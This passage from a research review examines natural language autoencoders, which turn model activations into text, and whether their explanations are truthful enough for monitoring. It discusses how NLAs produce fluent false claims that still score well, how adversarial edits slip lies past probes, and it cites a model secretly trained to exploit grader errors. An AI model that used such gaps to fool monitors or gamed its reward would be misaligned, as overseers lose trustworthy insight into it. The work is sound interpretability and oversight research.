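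The useful comparisons between explanations come from intermediate noise levels. The reader can recover the activation without the text when the copy is nearly clean, and can only predict an average, as before, when the copy is nearly pure noise. In the researchers' diagnostics on Qwen, about 96 percent of the variation used to rank competing explanations came from values of λ between −4 and 4.

The new reward also discourages some guesses. If the text says "right" but the activation points left, a reader that takes the word literally is led away from the evidence in the blurred copy, and the penalty can be severe. "Horizontal" would be safer. This may help explain why Flow-NLA produces fewer unsupported claims, but the experiments don't test that. The reward is still calculated without comparing the text with the source, so a false claim can earn reward if the reader has learned to use it.

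### Better text from a different reward

Flow-NLA keeps the writer's warm start, group-based reinforcement learning and KL penalty. The table compares it with the standard reward, called "point" because the reader predicts a single activation. The first three scores measure utility. Bad claims are those the judge marked as unsupported or contradicted.

| Target model and NLA | Classification | Continuation | Behaviour | Bad claims | Defects per explanation |
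|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, released | 79.4 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| Qwen, point | 79.7 | 97.6 | 74.9 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen, Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 96.6 | 72.9 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma, released | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.4 | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| Gemma, point | 84.2 | 96.2 | 82.4 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma, Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 96.2 | 84.8 | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus, point | 77.5 | 96.0 | 73.6 | 81.3% | 1.50 |
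| Apertus, Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 95.4 | 69.6 | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA slowed the decline in writing quality but did not stop it. Late in training, writing defects had grown by 0.23 to 0.32 per explanation, compared with 0.71 to 1.00 with the point reward. The share of bad claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start. Most utility scores were similar, but behaviour prediction was 2.0 points worse for Qwen and 4.0 points worse for Apertus. Even in Flow-NLA's best result, more than 60 percent of the assessed claims were unsupported.

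The methods also differed in ways other than the reward. In Flow-NLA, the reader had a different warm start, because it had to learn to remove noise. Flow-NLA also scored explanations with a running average of the reader's parameters, so that rewards would change more gradually, whereas the standard method uses the latest reader. A reader that changes more slowly might itself restrain drift. Lek and colleagues add that differences in model providers and in how the models ran limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the reward.

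Diagnostics for Flow-NLA on Qwen show that the reader adapted to the writer. Over the first 200 updates, the co-trained reader's score improved by 38.8 units on the latest explanations but by only 5.7 on explanations from the start of training. A frozen reader also scored the later explanations higher, at 0.466 compared with 0.332, so the writer's early progress did not depend entirely on new conventions shared with the co-trained reader.

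### What the warm start, penalty and reward contribute

The warm start has the most direct evidence of preventing garbled text, since some runs without it broke down. But it both teaches the writer to respond to an activation and gives it a readable style, and the early experiments can't show which of these prevented the breakdown. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report how many runs they tried.

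A warm start can also make text readable without making it true. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), Zhang and Turner started an NLA from implausible statements. Lek and colleagues cite the study as finding that different starting texts gave similar reconstruction accuracy. The starting texts therefore influence the explanations, and reconstruction alone does not correct them.

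The evidence for the KL penalty is weaker. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* credits it with preventing descriptions that the reader can exploit but people can't understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues more cautiously credit the penalty together with a suitable initialization. Their effects are hard to separate because the warm start creates the penalty's reference model, and a penalty towards an untrained writer that produces nonsense would tend to preserve the nonsense. No published experiment seems to keep the warm start, remove only the penalty and measure how the text changes.

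Changes to the reward provide the best evidence that the decline in writing quality is not inevitable. Removing the logarithm improved the writing at equal FVE, and Flow-NLA reduced the growth in defects. Both kept a warm start and a penalty. But changing the reward can also change how strongly the penalty restrains the writer. Comparing the writers at equal KL divergence would help separate these effects.

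Rewarding accuracy can create a new readability problem. Bazzani and Mossing used a language-model judge to reward verifiably true claims and penalize false ones. Using this reward for the last fifty steps of training made the explanations substantially more accurate, but when they used it throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. The individual claims in such text may be easier to defend, but readers learn less from it.

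The released NLAs also had more writing defects than the reruns with the same type of reward (for Qwen, 2.45 compared with 1.63). The warm-start texts and the selection of checkpoints differed, so this comparison can't identify the cause, but it does show that the reward isn't the only thing that affects the final prose.

### Readable to a model

Language models did almost all of the reading in these studies. Their success is some evidence against a private code, because they had not been trained with the models that wrote the explanations. In another test by Bazzani and Mossing, Qwen3-8B had to infer the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when given a few NLA explanations than when given the text itself. But the NLA model that wrote the explanations had started as a copy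 of Qwen3-8B, so the two could have shared habits that people don't have.

A model may also understand bad prose better than a person does. The utility judge could extract "this passage gives someone's real name" from an explanation with three incompatible names, while a person might remember one of the names or give up on the text. The writing judge's quotations prove that the flagged words are in the explanation, but they don't prove that people would find those words confusing or that the judge caught everything people would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their hand-graded explanations only for signs that the target model suspected a test. No published study appears to have measured whether people understand NLA explanations less well as reconstruction improves.

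## Fluent explanations that carry information through false claims

A well-written NLA explanation may still make false claims about the passage that produced the activation, and the reconstruction score gives little protection against this. In an experiment by Zhang and Turner, reported in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, an NLA warm-started on deliberately false statements reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with an ordinary warm start. Yet a language-model judge found only 0.7 percent of the first NLA's claims plausible.

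### A warm start on false statements

Zhang and Turner trained their NLAs on the open model Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code. For the false warm start, they told Claude to find the two or three most important features of a passage, as usual, but to state related nonsense instead of those features. One passage advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and broke off at the word "wheat". Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century, and that "wheat" ended a digression about Japanese pottery.

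After training, Zhang and Turner collected explanations for 1,000 new passages. Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims and scored every claim from 0 to 1 against the passage. They call the result plausibility rather than truth because a claim can fit the passage without describing what the model computed from it.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after reward training | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after reward training |
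|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reward training almost closed the reconstruction gap between the false-start NLA and the ordinary one. The false-start NLA became slightly more plausible. The ordinary NLA lost nearly two thirds of its plausibility but still ended about eleven times as plausible as the false-start NLA.

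The training did remove material that was useless to the reader. In one version of the experiment, every warm-start text ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, as the Roman senator Cato's speeches were said to. The writer learned to add the sentence every time, then dropped it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps of reward training. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. The share of explanations mentioning Carthage fell to 9 percent after 100 steps and 0.6 percent after 200. At the end, two out of 1,000 mentioned it, one of them in reference to Carthage College, and neither expressed affection for it.

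Explanations in these runs could be at most 150 tokens long, so a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space that the writer could use to distinguish one activation from another. The limit does not remove false claims that vary with the passage. If Claude falsely mentions Japanese pottery more often for some kinds of passage than for others, the mention can help the reader infer which kind of passage it was.

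### How a reader can use a false claim

Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons why reconstruction can succeed with such text. One is that a few true words provide most of the information used in reconstruction. Even when told to make everything false, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. Earlier work had found that the last paragraph of an explanation, which describes the final token, matters far more to reconstruction than the rest. Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA whose warm-start texts contained only this paragraph, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps.

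The false claims may instead be correlated with their sources. Suppose there are eight equally common topics and Claude makes a different false claim for each, such as one about Portuguese villages for crafts and one about naval battles for law. A reader that has learned the pairs gains ln 8 ≈ 2.08 nats from each false claim, as much as from the name of the topic. If Claude uses the matching claim only half the time and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random, the reader still gains about 0.41 nats. This is the reassignment argument applied to whole claims instead of single words.

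The evidence doesn't show which reason matters more. After the warm start, both NLAs had learned from texts that quoted the last word correctly, but reconstruction was much better with the ordinary texts. The quoted word alone therefore can't explain the ordinary NLA's score at that stage. The experiment with last paragraphs used Claude's ordinary guesses, so it shows that the last paragraph can be enough, but not that it was enough for the false-start NLA. Removing the last paragraph from that NLA's explanations would be a more direct test.

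A false claim can also contain a correct word. For a passage about exercise that broke off at "exer", the false-start NLA described a book on exercise programmes for rehabilitation. The passage wasn't about a book, but the word "exercise" was right, so a reader can still use it.

### Themes, names and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar mixture in their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. Their claim judge also rated how specific each claim about the source text was. A thematic claim might be that a text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, an entity claim that it mentions a figure named Jungjong, and a detailed claim that it contains a particular quotation. Zhang and Turner report that 64 percent of the thematic claims in that study were plausible, compared with 28 percent of the entity claims and 24 percent of the detailed claims. Most of the false claims were still related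 to the text.

To find out which claims the reader used, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted them one at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error. Deleting a true claim raised the error more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Both trends were noisy, so an auditor can't reliably use these changes in error to determine which individual claims are true.

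The same results suggest why confabulations persist. A true claim may help the reader most, but a related false claim can still help more than no claim. A writer that isn't sure which Korean king a text mentions may therefore do better by guessing than by leaving the name out.

Repetition was a more practical signal. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token had also appeared earlier. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, so the researchers read explanations for themes and give more weight to recurring details. However, the explanations are not independent. The same NLA produces them from neighbouring activations that have much in common, so a mistake can also recur.

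### Does training make the claims less true?

Plausibility fell substantially in Zhang and Turner's ordinary run, but Lek and colleagues found a modest increase in bad claims, and the rate stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the flat rate as a sign that reward training probably doesn't encourage confabulation directly.

Claude Opus 4.6 is much larger and far more capable than Qwen2.5-7B, and its NLA made many more plausible claims even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. A weak writer may be less able to state facts correctly and may rely more on phrases that help its reader whether or not they are true. Zhang and Turner also used 20,000 documents, while Anthropic's recipe for the same Qwen model used 100,000, and their explanations were much shorter than the roughly 500 tokens allowed for the Claude models.

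The judges also applied different rules. Zhang and Turner's judge gave partial credit to half-true claims but scored nonsensical claims as zero. If the writing gets worse during training, as it did in Anthropic's runs, some of the bad writing will lower the plausibility score under this rule. A judge that extracts only checkable claims might leave out the nonsensical ones. No one seems to have run both judges on the same explanations.

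A change in the mix of claims could also lower the average. Suppose that 64 percent of thematic claims and 24 percent of detailed claims are true throughout training. If an explanation starts with equal numbers of each, 44 percent of its claims are true. If training makes four in five claims detailed, the share falls to 32 percent, even though neither kind of claim has become less reliable. Reporting the rate for each kind of claim at each checkpoint would reveal this.

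The studies changed several of these things at once, so they can't show which one caused the disagreement. Better reconstruction didn't make an ordinary NLA's claims more accurate overall in any of the studies.

### Which activation, and which account of it

People who use an NLA to monitor a model need to choose between competing explanations of the same activation. Training doesn't include that choice, because the reader only has to rebuild one activation from one explanation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* measures the difference between these two tasks using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B.

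The NLA's own reader stood in for a human monitor. It turned each account c into a predicted activation ĥ(c), and the account's score was the cosine similarity to the true activation h:

score(c) = cos(ĥ(c), h)

This arrangement favours the NLA because the reader was trained with the writer, and because a human monitor would never have h for comparison. The first test compared the writer's explanation of each of 40 conversations with eight explanations of other conversations. The right explanation won all 320 comparisons.

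In the second test, another model changed one, two or four claims in each explanation while keeping nearly all the wording. For example, one explanation made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and the altered version replaced "trademark" with "copyright". The original won between 56 and 64 percent of comparisons, where chance is 50. With a single changed claim it won 60.2 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from 47.1 to 72.8, which is compatible with chance. Mechanical word swaps that weren't intended to make a claim false gave between 48 and 51 percent. The reader may therefore respond a little to meaning, but the intervals overlap.

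A rival explanation with one false claim increased the reconstruction error by only 0.06 degrees on average, compared with 1.78 degrees for a light paraphrase that kept every claim and 23.86 degrees for an explanation of another conversation. Rewording a true explanation therefore increased the error more than introducing a false claim while keeping almost the same wording.

There is a serious weakness in the test, which the author acknowledges as an assumption: the writer's own explanation counts as the true account. Many NLA claims are false to begin with. If the original claim and its replacement are both false, even a perfect judge of truth has no reason to prefer either. Let t be the share of cases in which the original claim is true. A perfect judge would choose the original in all of those cases and in half of the others, which gives

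t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2

With t = 0.2, that is 60 percent, close to the figure in the test. The claims chosen for rewriting may have been true more often than this, and the tiny angles suggest that the reader was insensitive in any case. But the win rate alone can't show whether the reader ignores truth or the writer rarely makes true claims. Checking the original claims against the conversations would help.

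The author proposes adding a reward to NLA training based on comparisons between true and rival accounts. A small probe on the reader's output scored 0.903, where chance is 0.5, at distinguishing original explanations from rewordings that kept their meaning. A reader trained to prefer true accounts might therefore learn to recognize the writer's style rather than whether an account is true.

### Whether identifying a state explains it

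All the rival accounts in that test concerned facts about the conversation. But people who audit a model often want to know what a state does, for example whether it makes the model hide something. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that even perfect reconstruction can't verify claims about these effects.

Suppose an explanation links an activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and includes the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words identify the activation, and the claim describes what it does. The score depends only on how accurately a reader can reconstruct the activation from the explanation, so if the words are enough for that, deleting the claim leaves the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the user's social class, changes the score only if it changes the reconstruction.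 A false claim therefore scores as well as a true one if it leads to an equally accurate reconstruction.

The paper contrasts this with an intervention, in which researchers change an internal state and observe the model's output. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 appeared to represent Texas before it answered "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the description of the feature had been wrong, the expected change would probably not have appeared, whereas a reconstruction score includes no comparable prediction.

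Anthropic's deletion results are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. Deleting false claims related to the text mattered more than deleting unrelated ones, as one would expect if the reader responds to how close a claim brings it to the activation. True claims about a text usually bring it close too. Every claim in the test was about the text, so the results provide no evidence about claims concerning the model's purposes.

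The best reply comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited explanations and used the edits to steer the model. In the explanation of the "grab it" couplet, they replaced the rabbit and words related to it with a mouse and the equivalent words. They then reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, a system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation made the model give odd numbers more often than steering in a random direction did. That edit didn't contain the answer, so the explanation seems to have captured something that influenced the model's choice.

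The critique accepts these results but concludes from the edit only that the words point to a region of activation space that affects behaviour. The edit doesn't show that the state there is a belief about reward, since a representation of the instructions could respond in the same way. The steering tested the description, but the reconstruction score did not, because a wrong description that led to the same region would have scored just as high.

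This answer is convincing about the score but weaker as an objection to using NLAs in practice, because the reader makes the steering test easy to set up. An explanation can also be useful evidence even if its score doesn't show that it is true. In one case where the truth was known, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents a model that had been secretly taught to exploit known errors in the systems that score its answers. Agents with an NLA could find this cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed.

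Claims about causes have done less well in another kind of test. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Knowing what a state does should help with such predictions.

The critique recommends reporting the two kinds of claim separately and testing a sample of the characterizing claims by steering before anyone relies on them in an audit. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim, and there is no difference to steer with. For hidden motives in a deployed model, several descriptions may still fit the steering results.

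### Paying the writer for accurate claims

A more direct remedy is to put accuracy into the reward, as Bazzani and Mossing did for 50 steps after 500 steps of ordinary training. For each passage, the writer produced a group of eight explanations. Claude Opus 4.8 received the explanations in random order, together with the passage and four continuations of it, and gave each explanation a score s from 1 to 9. The training then added

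0.0213 · (s − 5) / 4

to the reconstruction reward. An explanation with the top score thus gained 0.0213, and one with the lowest lost as much. The researchers chose this weight so that the judge would account for about half of the variation in reward.

The judge's instructions gave high credit to specific, correct claims and almost none to safe generalities. An earlier attempt, which penalized false claims throughout training, had produced the vague text mentioned in the previous section. For a passage announcing an event of a university's Korean Language Program, the ordinary NLA placed a Berkeley student organization at Loyola in Chicago, while the supervised one produced an "academic event or presentation announcement" that was "likely" in a university setting.

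The short final phase largely avoided this, and a judge's vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The main drawback was that the NLA became less likely to report a concept the researchers had injected into the activations. They found no other meaningful loss on their tests.

That loss may occur because the judge checks claims against the passage and its continuations, not against the activation. If the activation represents something that appears in neither the passage nor the continuations, the writer can lose reward for reporting it accurately. The injected concepts imitate this situation, which is also where an NLA would be most valuable.

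The writer can still get around the reward in other ways. The reward doesn't add or subtract points for claims about the model's inner state, so the writer can keep inventing them if they help reconstruction. It can also guess likely facts about the passage that the activation doesn't contain. Opus also judged the final accuracy, so some of the reported improvement could reflect what Opus accepts. An independent judge, or people checking a sample, could measure how much.

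Bazzani and Mossing also gave the writer more information, which might reduce the need to guess. One version received activations from 28 layers instead of one, and another added a learned summary of the activations at earlier positions. The extra layers helped the NLA recover secret words that some models represented in their early layers, and the summary helped it date old books. Neither helped it tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The reader still reconstructed only one activation from one layer, so information from other layers or positions earned reward only if it improved that reconstruction.

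More input also made copying easier. A writer that received 12 neighbouring activations quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the passage, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary writer. A separate reader given only the last 12 tokens of the text reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 for this NLA. These quotations are accurate, and a factuality judge would presumably approve of them, but an auditor could get the same information from the transcript.

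### Training the explained model

A writer can't truthfully report a detail that the activation doesn't contain. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* found signs of this problem when it applied the claim-flipping test described earlier to 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. Only 2.1 percent of the flips lowered the reconstruction score by more than 0.05, even though the full explanations scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, since a control recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. But linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the activations) were also about three times worse at recovering specific facts than the general topic.

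Rewarding the writer for claims that the reconstruction depends on didn't solve the problem. The reward rose because the writer merged and repackaged its sentences, which changed the units that the metric counted, but an independent check of the individual claims found no improvement. Training the model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions did harm because it removed details that probes could previously read.

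The paper's own method, RECAP, trains the explained model to keep chosen facts readable in its activations. During the model's training, small linear predictors read an activation and try to recover these facts. The model minimizes

language-modelling loss + w · loss of the predictors

where w is the weight on readability. The facts come from outside the model, so its own reconstruction can't define what counts as correct. Afterwards, the author fits new probes to check that the facts are readable to something other than the original predictors, and trains a new NLA on the activations.

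With this method, new writers in the small template-based models stated the chosen facts truthfully nearly every time, both with their own reader and with an independent one. Under standard training, writers had stated even fully readable facts correctly between 44 and 96 percent of the time, depending on the run. No private codes appeared in five runs of the new method, and language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats per token.

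Results were more mixed for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. For this model, the chosen facts were whether particular words were present. The table gives the probes' AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Training | Probe AUC | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.77–0.80 | – |
| RECAP, 64 words | 0.97–0.99 | 0.010 |
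| RECAP, 512 words | 0.97–0.99 | 0.14–0.20 |

An increase of 0.010 nats raises perplexity, the effective number of choices for the next token, by about 1 percent, and the uncertainty range includes zero. For 512 words the increase is between 15 and 22 percent, though that run also put ten times as much weight on the predictors. A new writer stated the chosen content truthfully only 44 to 46 percent of the time, and the control almost never did. So making a fact readable to a probe didn't guarantee that it would appear in the text.

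The probe still distinguished the writer's true claims from its false ones, with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. An adversary then edited explanations to include lies while keeping a high reconstruction score. The edits removed about 87 percent of the penalty the lies would otherwise have caused. With RECAP, the probe detected the lies at an AUC of 0.95, while the control probe fell to 0.51, no better than chance.

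This is stronger evidence than a reconstruction score, because the adversary can rewrite the explanation without changing the activation that the probe reads. It wouldn't protect against a model that learned to change the activation itself. The predictors can also be gamed. With 512 rare words, an early version achieved a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, and the activations became no more readable. Preventing this required giving present and absent words equal weight. Probes also go out of date. Their accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 steps when the model kept training without RECAP, although realigning the probes restored it.

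The larger restriction is that developers must choose the facts in advance, have correct labels for them and retrain the model. Labels for whether a word is present can be taken from the text alone, but no comparable labels exist for whether a model intends to deceive someone. The argument for honest Bayesian explanations has the same problem with people's intentions.
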